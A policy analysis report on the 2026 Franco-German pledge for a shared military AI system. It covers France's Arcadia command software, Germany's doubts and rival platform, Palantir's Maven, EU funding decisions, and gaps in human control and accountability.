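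Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is a set of NATO standards that lets countries connect their national systems during a joint operation. Justel said that Arcadia follows the standards and that Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven is "compliant with the principles of FMN", that it had met two NATO standards for data security and that it was working towards official certification. Complying with the principles falls short of certification, so Justel seems to have been right that Maven had not integrated the standards. That may soon have changed, since the American colonel in charge of Maven at NATO's military headquarters was already working to complete the certification.

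Neither France nor NATO appears to have published results for Arcadia by early December. A good result would mostly show that Arcadia can exchange data with allied systems, not whether its AI identifies vehicles correctly or whether the mesh still works when an enemy is jamming it. Thales, one of Arcadia's makers, also tested HexaForce at the exercise, a product of its own that it was preparing to sell to NATO countries.

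### The unnamed German solutions

The declaration gives no criteria for a "comparable" German solution. The wording covers security, AI and cloud services, so the German government could propose several products that each provide some of these.

One candidate is Helsing, a Munich company that makes AI software to improve weapons and support battlefield decisions. Another is Airbus Defence and Space, headquartered near Munich. Ruitenberg mentions its Multi-Domain Combat Cloud as a competitor to HexaForce. The company has also signed a partnership with the start-up Comand AI to supply European command software to allied forces, including NATO, according to Aviation Defence Universe.

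Airbus also helped develop Arcadia, so it could appear on both sides of a Franco-German comparison. This could make a joint system easier, since the same company would know both countries' requirements, but it could also revive the rivalry between Airbus and French manufacturers that contributed to the end of the joint fighter. Systematic's SitaWare is an established European product, but it does not fit the declaration's wording because it is Danish.

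The German contribution could also be a cloud rather than command software. The armed forces want a secure cloud to which no foreign company has built-in access. A cloud would fit the word "backbone" better than the ministry's data analysis platform would. The governments probably left out company names because Germany had not chosen a supplier, and naming one in a declaration by the chancellor would have looked like a promise to buy from it.

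### Who is supposed to follow it up

The declaration does not make any official responsible for the backbone. The obvious forum for it is the new dialogue between Germany's state secretary for armament and innovation and the head of France's DGA, the *délégué général pour l'armement*. They will meet within the Franco-German Armament and Innovation Committee (FGAIC) to discuss all relevant questions of joint armaments and defence innovation.

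The French seat went to Patrick Pailloux, whom the government chose in November 2025 to lead the DGA. He previously ran the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI and was technical director of the foreign intelligence service. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) interprets his appointment to the DGA as a shift from experimenting with military AI to securing it and making it a permanent part of the armed forces. But the army, the general staff and the digital commission have led the work on Arcadia, so Pailloux would need to involve them in any serious talks about it.

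The declaration gives the backbone no budget, deadline, lead company or joint programme office, and sets no date for a report on the examination. Without a report, nobody outside the two ministries can tell whether the examination has ended or even begun. A useful first step would be a shared list of requirements, such as how many command posts the system must connect and which data each country would keep to itself. Officials could write one in a few months without choosing a product.

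On 19 June, four weeks before Nörvenich, French Defence Minister Catherine Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The ministry's stated reason was that France must be ready for a possible major war by 2030. The EU treaties let member states depart from ordinary procurement rules to protect such interests, so the decision could make it easier to give contracts to French companies. That would help France move quickly but make a truly joint purchase with Germany less likely.

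### Whether Europe has an alternative

Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French critic of the European plans, leads the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. In May he told Politico that "today there is no real competitor for Palantir" and that Europeans had to offer something relevant within months or years, "and not a decade". He thought NATO could reduce the risk of depending on one supplier by making companies build systems that work together, so that a dissatisfied country could switch suppliers.

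Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, similarly argued from results, saying the software had proved itself on every serious battlefield. He compared the German debate to talk of witchcraft. The company said it would welcome connecting Maven to Arcadia. A spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters said that Maven allows interoperability and that countries are free to choose their own systems.

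The usual reply concerns dependence rather than performance. The Next Web accepts that Palantir's technology works but questions whether Europe's most sensitive military systems should rely on an American company when relations with Washington are uncertain. Justel reported that European partners had chosen Maven "because there's no choice" and would switch if Europeans could build an alternative. This account is second-hand and Justel has a product to promote, but the Dutch two-year deadline is consistent with it.

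Control matters more than a modest difference in performance, because an army can plan around slower software but not around software that stops working. The argument is weaker when the alternative does not exist yet. Vandier spoke before the June trial and the release of Thales's HexaForce, so the gap has probably narrowed. No European product has a comparable record in a large war. The closest is Ukraine's own DELTA system, which the country sometimes uses together with Palantir's software.

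Governments can keep Maven at NATO while they build a European system. Bruno de San Nicola, a French colonel working at NATO, wrote in December 2025 that Maven provides a proven capability now, while Artemis represents the technological autonomy Europe will need in the long term. Having both systems costs more than having one, but it avoids a gap in capability and permanent dependence. The Franco-German pledge is compatible with this approach, since it does not require either country to give anything up.

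A European system would still contain American parts. RSIS cites ASGARD, the French military's AI supercomputer, which has operated since September 2025. France fully controls its operation, but an American company designed it and its chips come from Nvidia. This dependence is less dangerous than relying on a foreign service, because chips that an army already owns keep working after a political quarrel. But the US government could still slow the system's expansion by blocking further chip sales.

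### Human control, testing and accountability

The Nörvenich declaration has no terms on human control, testing or accountability for military AI. The EU's AI Act does not supply them, since it exempts systems that are only for military purposes. In the declaration's passage on nuclear deterrence, the governments promise to comply fully with their international legal obligations, but they do not repeat this promise in the sentence on the backbone.

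National rules and the laws of war apply instead. Both countries must distinguish between civilians and military targets and take precautions before an attack, whatever software they use. As parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must also check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. It is debatable whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets, although a wrong recommendation can have the same result as a faulty weapon.

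French joint doctrine of 2019, which Thales (2026) cites, defines command as a responsibility entrusted to a member of the armed forces, including giving orders and assessing the results. The French Army's AI concept of February 2020 requires that AI allow human control and that the military hierarchy remain responsible, according to the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan (2023). In Germany, the Soldiers Act makes superiors responsible for their orders and forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for an AI system or a minimum time for checking its suggestions.

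Manufacturers say that humans remain in control. Patrick Moreau of Thales said of HexaForce that "there is no automated action" and that the operator decides whether to push the button. But at 1,000 missions a day, a single officer approving them all without sleep would have 86 seconds for each. Palantir's figures for Maven raise the same problem. If 50 analysts working twelve-hour days processed 1,000 targets in a day, each target got about 36 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people working the same hours, each would have got 24 hours. Some of the time saved was surely spent on copying and searching, which is no loss, but some may have been spent on noticing mistakes.

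Replacing an American supplier does not solve this. Clara Bünger, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, told DW that the problem with intelligence software is "not where the software comes from, but the logic behind it". Franziska Görlitz of the civil rights group GFF called such tools black boxes whose conclusions outsiders cannot trace. Both were talking about the surveillance of citizens, which German courts can review. The Constitutional Court restricted automated police data analysis in 2023. Military targeting gets much less public scrutiny, so it is at least as important there that an officer can see why the software made a suggestion.

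A shared system would add a problem that neither country's rules address. A German officer could order a strike recommended by software that French officials had tested with French data. The officer would be responsible under German law, but if the strike went wrong, German investigators might need French records to find out why. The two governments could agree to keep a log of every recommendation, share test results and give each other's investigators access. They could do this while they are still examining the backbone, before either country has bought anything.

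## The dispute over Arcadia, September to December 2026

On 3 September 2026, seven weeks after the Nörvenich meeting, Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali of Politico reported, based on internal German government notes, that Germany had doubts about Arcadia, the French command software that the two governments had named in their pledge on military AI. The notes are not public. The fullest open summary of the report is *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* by TNW (The Next Web), which had not seen the notes. The German defence ministry declined to comment to Politico, and the French ministry did not respond.

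### The German notes

German officials fear that Arcadia would make their armed forces dependent on a French company instead of an American one because, in their assessment, its data and technology come exclusively from French defence companies. They name Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus.

Airbus fits badly on that list. The French and German states own almost equal stakes in it, and its defence division has its headquarters near Munich. The officials surely know this, so they may have meant the company's French operations. Their list also names the companies that built the version soldiers tried in the first half of 2026. The main contracts were still open in October, and a Danish company was competing for them, so the final product may be less French than the one the officials assessed.

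In June, The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026) had described Arcadia as "European-developed", with the same four companies behind it. Whether those companies count as European or French depends on whether they are compared with Palantir or with a German competitor.

France is very unlikely to cut Germany off overnight, as Washington did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. The more realistic risks are slower. Developers could put the French army's requests first when they plan updates, a sole supplier could raise its prices, and Germany might need French permission to share the software with a third country. European allies have had such disputes before. When Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, its partners had trouble delivering joint weapons that contained German parts.

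The officials also want to protect a German project. Work with France on Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform", according to the notes. This objection is separate from the one about dependence and would apply even if Arcadia had suppliers from many countries. TNW points out that critics regularly accuse Germany of favouring its own defence industry, while German officials tend to see French appeals to European sovereignty as marketing for French firms.

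Still, the officials accept that Germany will have to share information with the French system so that whatever Germany builds later can work alongside it. That probably means sharing technical details, such as data formats, as well as battlefield information.

### Why the Commission turned Arcadia down

According to the notes, France also tried without success to keep €3.3 million in grants that the European Commission had initially earmarked for Arcadia. The Commission had found that Arcadia did not qualify as a European Defence Project of Common Interest (EDPCI), a status that gives a group of countries access to EU defence funds. The similarly named IPCEI status only permits national subsidies.

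The Commission's finding is public, and it is older than the Franco-German pledge. It appears in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), dated 3 July, two weeks before the Nörvenich meeting. The Commission had invited proposals in February and received nine from the member states by the end of May. To qualify, a project has to meet several conditions:

- It strengthens the competitiveness of Europe's defence industry.
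- It contributes to military capabilities that are critical for the EU's security.
- It takes account of related EU and NATO projects.
- It is inclusive and benefits a wider part of the EU.
- It is significant in size, and its likely benefits outweigh its cost.

Five proposals passed, covering drones and drone defence, the sea and seabed, space, air and missile defence, and the EU's eastern border. The smallest group has 15 countries and the largest includes 26 member states. Planned financing for all five totals about €190 billion by 2036, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

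Arcadia was one of four proposals that did "not yet fully comply". The others were for ground robots, artillery and a shared defence data space for AI. The Commission said that the objectives of all four were not clear enough and that the proposals were not mature enough, including in their ambition to bring together "the diversity of relevant industrial players and solutions".

It is hard to tell which reason counted most against Arcadia because the reasons are shared. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project seemed "too typically French", whereas successful bids included around ten manufacturers from several countries. The French original, La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026), has "trop franco-français", which is closer to "too exclusively French" and fits the Commission's wording better. The suppliers' nationality is therefore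 a plausible main reason, but the vague objectives may have mattered just as much.

The Commission checked that every member state had heard about each project and had the chance to take part. If the German government considers Arcadia too French, it had at least one opportunity to change that by joining, although joining would not by itself have given German companies important work. It is unclear which countries, if any, joined France in the proposal.

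The lost grant is small for a programme that will reportedly cost several billion euros. In March the European Commission (2026) set aside €325 million for these projects, or €65 million each if the five successful ones share it equally. Recognition as a common European project was worth more than the grant, because recognised projects can also hope for money from the planned European Competitiveness Fund. France is also trying to sell Arcadia to allies as a European product, which is harder now that the Commission has declined to recognise it.

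France can apply again when the Commission next invites proposals. The Commission saw "solid potential" in all four rejected projects and wrote that they may receive EU money for further development in the meantime. It is therefore unclear why France could not keep the €3.3 million. It is also unclear whether France has received anything since. A second application would be stronger with companies from other countries, which gave France a practical reason to want German products mentioned alongside Arcadia in the July declaration.

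### Germany's own platform

Arcadia was on the agenda for talks between Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Defence Minister Boris Pistorius in the week after Politico's report, according to a separate note its reporters saw. No result of those talks appears to be public. That same week, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, the head of the German military's cyber command, described a German alternative in the business newspaper Handelsblatt.

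The armed forces were evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up decisions on the battlefield, Reuters reported on 10 September. Most of the tools come from German companies. Daum was "optimistic that we will have a prototype in the second quarter of 2027" and expected full implementation in 2028. The project has the same purpose as the data integration platform in the notes, so it is very probably that platform or part of it.

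The Bundeswehr's search for an alternative to Palantir was still at an early stage. *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026) describes a "Markterkundung", a market survey in which a public buyer finds out what companies could supply before it opens a tender. The title refers to an introduction in 2027, but Daum expected only a prototype that year, in the second quarter. TNW's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* puts the prototype 18 months away, although that quarter was only seven to ten months off.

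The list of candidates seems to have grown a lot since Germany ruled out Palantir in April. Wolfenstein (2026), in *The German Armed Forces are foregoing Palantir and are examining alternatives*, named three companies: Almato of Stuttgart, Orcrist of Berlin and ChapsVision of Paris. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026) listed products from Helsing, SAP and Atos, but noted that Daum had not named any provider. The two lists have no company in common, so at least one was probably incomplete or partly guesswork.

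According to TNW, the hardest part of the German plan is making the chosen tools work together, since one of Palantir's selling points is that its functions already sit in a single system. If Germany chose six tools and linked each directly to every other, engineers would have to build and maintain 15 connections. A common data layer would reduce that to six, one for each tool, and let the armed forces replace a tool without changing the other five. Whoever controls that layer would have great power over the suppliers, which helps explain why German officials want it to be national.

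They do not object to French software as such. ChapsVision is among the few foreign companies in the German survey, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency chose one of its products in May, according to DW. ChapsVision has bought 29 firms so far. To appeal to governments that prefer local suppliers, its chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, plans to buy companies in other countries so that ChapsVision is "German in Germany, Italian in Italy". He was speaking to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*.

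A French tool inside a German platform is a much smaller commitment than a French platform, because Germany can remove the tool if it disappoints. TNW also puts Germany's share of European defence technology funding in 2025 at 90%, so the government has many young German companies hoping for these contracts.

### France's case for Arcadia

French Defence Minister Catherine Vautrin had told the Senate in June that the ministry fully supported Arcadia. She described it as a sovereign replacement for Maven that would follow NATO's standards and work with allied systems. The German notes did not change France's course. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Politico's report, France presented Arcadia to the press. It will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest, according to Lausson.

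France does not appear to have published a budget for Arcadia. La Lettre calls it a "multi-billion-euro programme", but the publicly available summary of its report gives no breakdown or timeframe. Thales built a competitor to Maven in five months and plans to bid for every layer of Arcadia, while the armed forces want to open the programme to more companies.

That openness, which General Justel had already promised in June, is the main French answer to the charge of dependence. In October Boursorama described Arcadia as a digital "ecosystem" that France wanted to build up against the American giants. The quotation in Lausson's headline, "il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines" (we must refuse to depend on American solutions), does not address the German worry about depending on France.

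An open design protects a buyer from being tied to one company. If Thales won every layer, however, this protection would have little practical effect, at least until a competitor had a replacement ready. Openness also does not settle which decisions the French state could make alone, such as when to change the interfaces or which countries may buy the system. Germany would be better protected if it had access to the source code and a vote on such changes. France does not appear to have publicly offered either.

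The French military has begun to promote Arcadia to allies, but no foreign customer is publicly known. Poland could be a candidate. Its defence ministry signed a letter of intent with Palantir but was also evaluating European providers in June, according to an unnamed Bloomberg source. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the quality of the European products an "open question", and Loïc Mougeolle, who runs the French command software start-up Comand AI, acknowledged that European military software is not yet world-class. Foreign buyers may well wait until the French army has used Arcadia for a while, which would put most sales in 2028 or later.

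| | Arcadia | German platform |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in autumn 2026 | Tried in exercises; main contracts open | Market survey of 30 tools |
| Companies | Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus so far; Systematic and ChapsVision are competing for contracts | Mostly German; ChapsVision among the few foreign ones |
| Next step | Enters service at the end of 2027 at the earliest | Prototype in the second quarter of 2027, full use in 2028 |
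| Cost | Reportedly several billion euros | No public figure |
| Known foreign customers | None | None |

There was little news after October. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a main contract, a new application for EU funding or any result of the joint examination they promised in July.

### Three possible outcomes

TNW wrote in September that Arcadia could become one component of a shared European system, a French contribution that runs alongside German technology, or a national platform that only exchanges data with its neighbours. These outcomes require very different amounts of trust, and all three were still possible in December.

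| Outcome | Open interfaces | Ownership of code | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component of a shared system | Common rules for all components | Both states can read and change the shared code | Joint office decides on updates, access and exports |
| French part beside German technology | A stable connection between the two | France keeps its code; Germany has a lasting right to run it | Joint testing and notice of changes |
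| Separate national systems | Agreed formats for messages | Each country keeps its own | Rules on which data to exchange |

In a shared system, French and German headquarters would run the same core software, with components from companies in both countries. Each government would need the right to transfer maintenance to another company if the original supplier failed or refused. The two governments would also have to agree on who leads the work and who owns the results, the same questions that caused the joint fighter project to fail. Software is easier to divide than an aircraft because engineers can replace one component at a time, but someone still has to decide what goes into the core.

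The middle option has no joint core. Germany could, for example, connect its own analysis tools to Arcadia's network of field servers. German soldiers would have to be able to run the French part themselves, since Daum has refused to let company staff see national data. Germany would also want a neutral third party to hold a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier went bankrupt or stopped its support. France would lose little by agreeing and would gain its first large foreign user.

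Separate national systems need the least agreement, and NATO already has standards for connecting them. But a common format doesn't make exchanging data safe, because the systems can still count the same evidence twice. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be hostile or not, and a drone's video raises the probability that it is hostile to 80%. The French and German systems both receive the video, calculate the same 80% and send it to each other. If each counts the other's message as independent evidence, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and both screens show 94% on the basis of a single video. To prevent this, every message has to record which observations it is based on, and both systems have to check that record.

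Separate systems seem the most likely outcome. The German officials' notes suggest this, and so do the timetables, since both countries plan to choose suppliers before agreeing on anything joint. They would pay for much of the same work twice, but each could keep its own companies in business and go ahead without the other's permission.

The two armies have one supplier in common, the Danish company Systematic. The German armed forces use its command software, SitaWare, in command posts and vehicles, and have bought licences for a mobile version, according to Rozouvan's *Bundeswehr started planning for SitaWare Edge within MESBw in 2025*. The French military bought SitaWare in 2025, and Systematic is competing for work on Arcadia. ChapsVision is also competing for contracts in both countries. If either company won contracts in both, it would have a commercial reason to make the two systems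 compatible, whatever the governments decide.

A common interface would cost least if France and Germany agreed on it before the German prototype is due in spring 2027, because companies could then design for it from the start. If the two governments agreed only after France had awarded its main contracts and Germany had narrowed down its 30 candidates, each would have to pay its suppliers to rebuild what they had already delivered.
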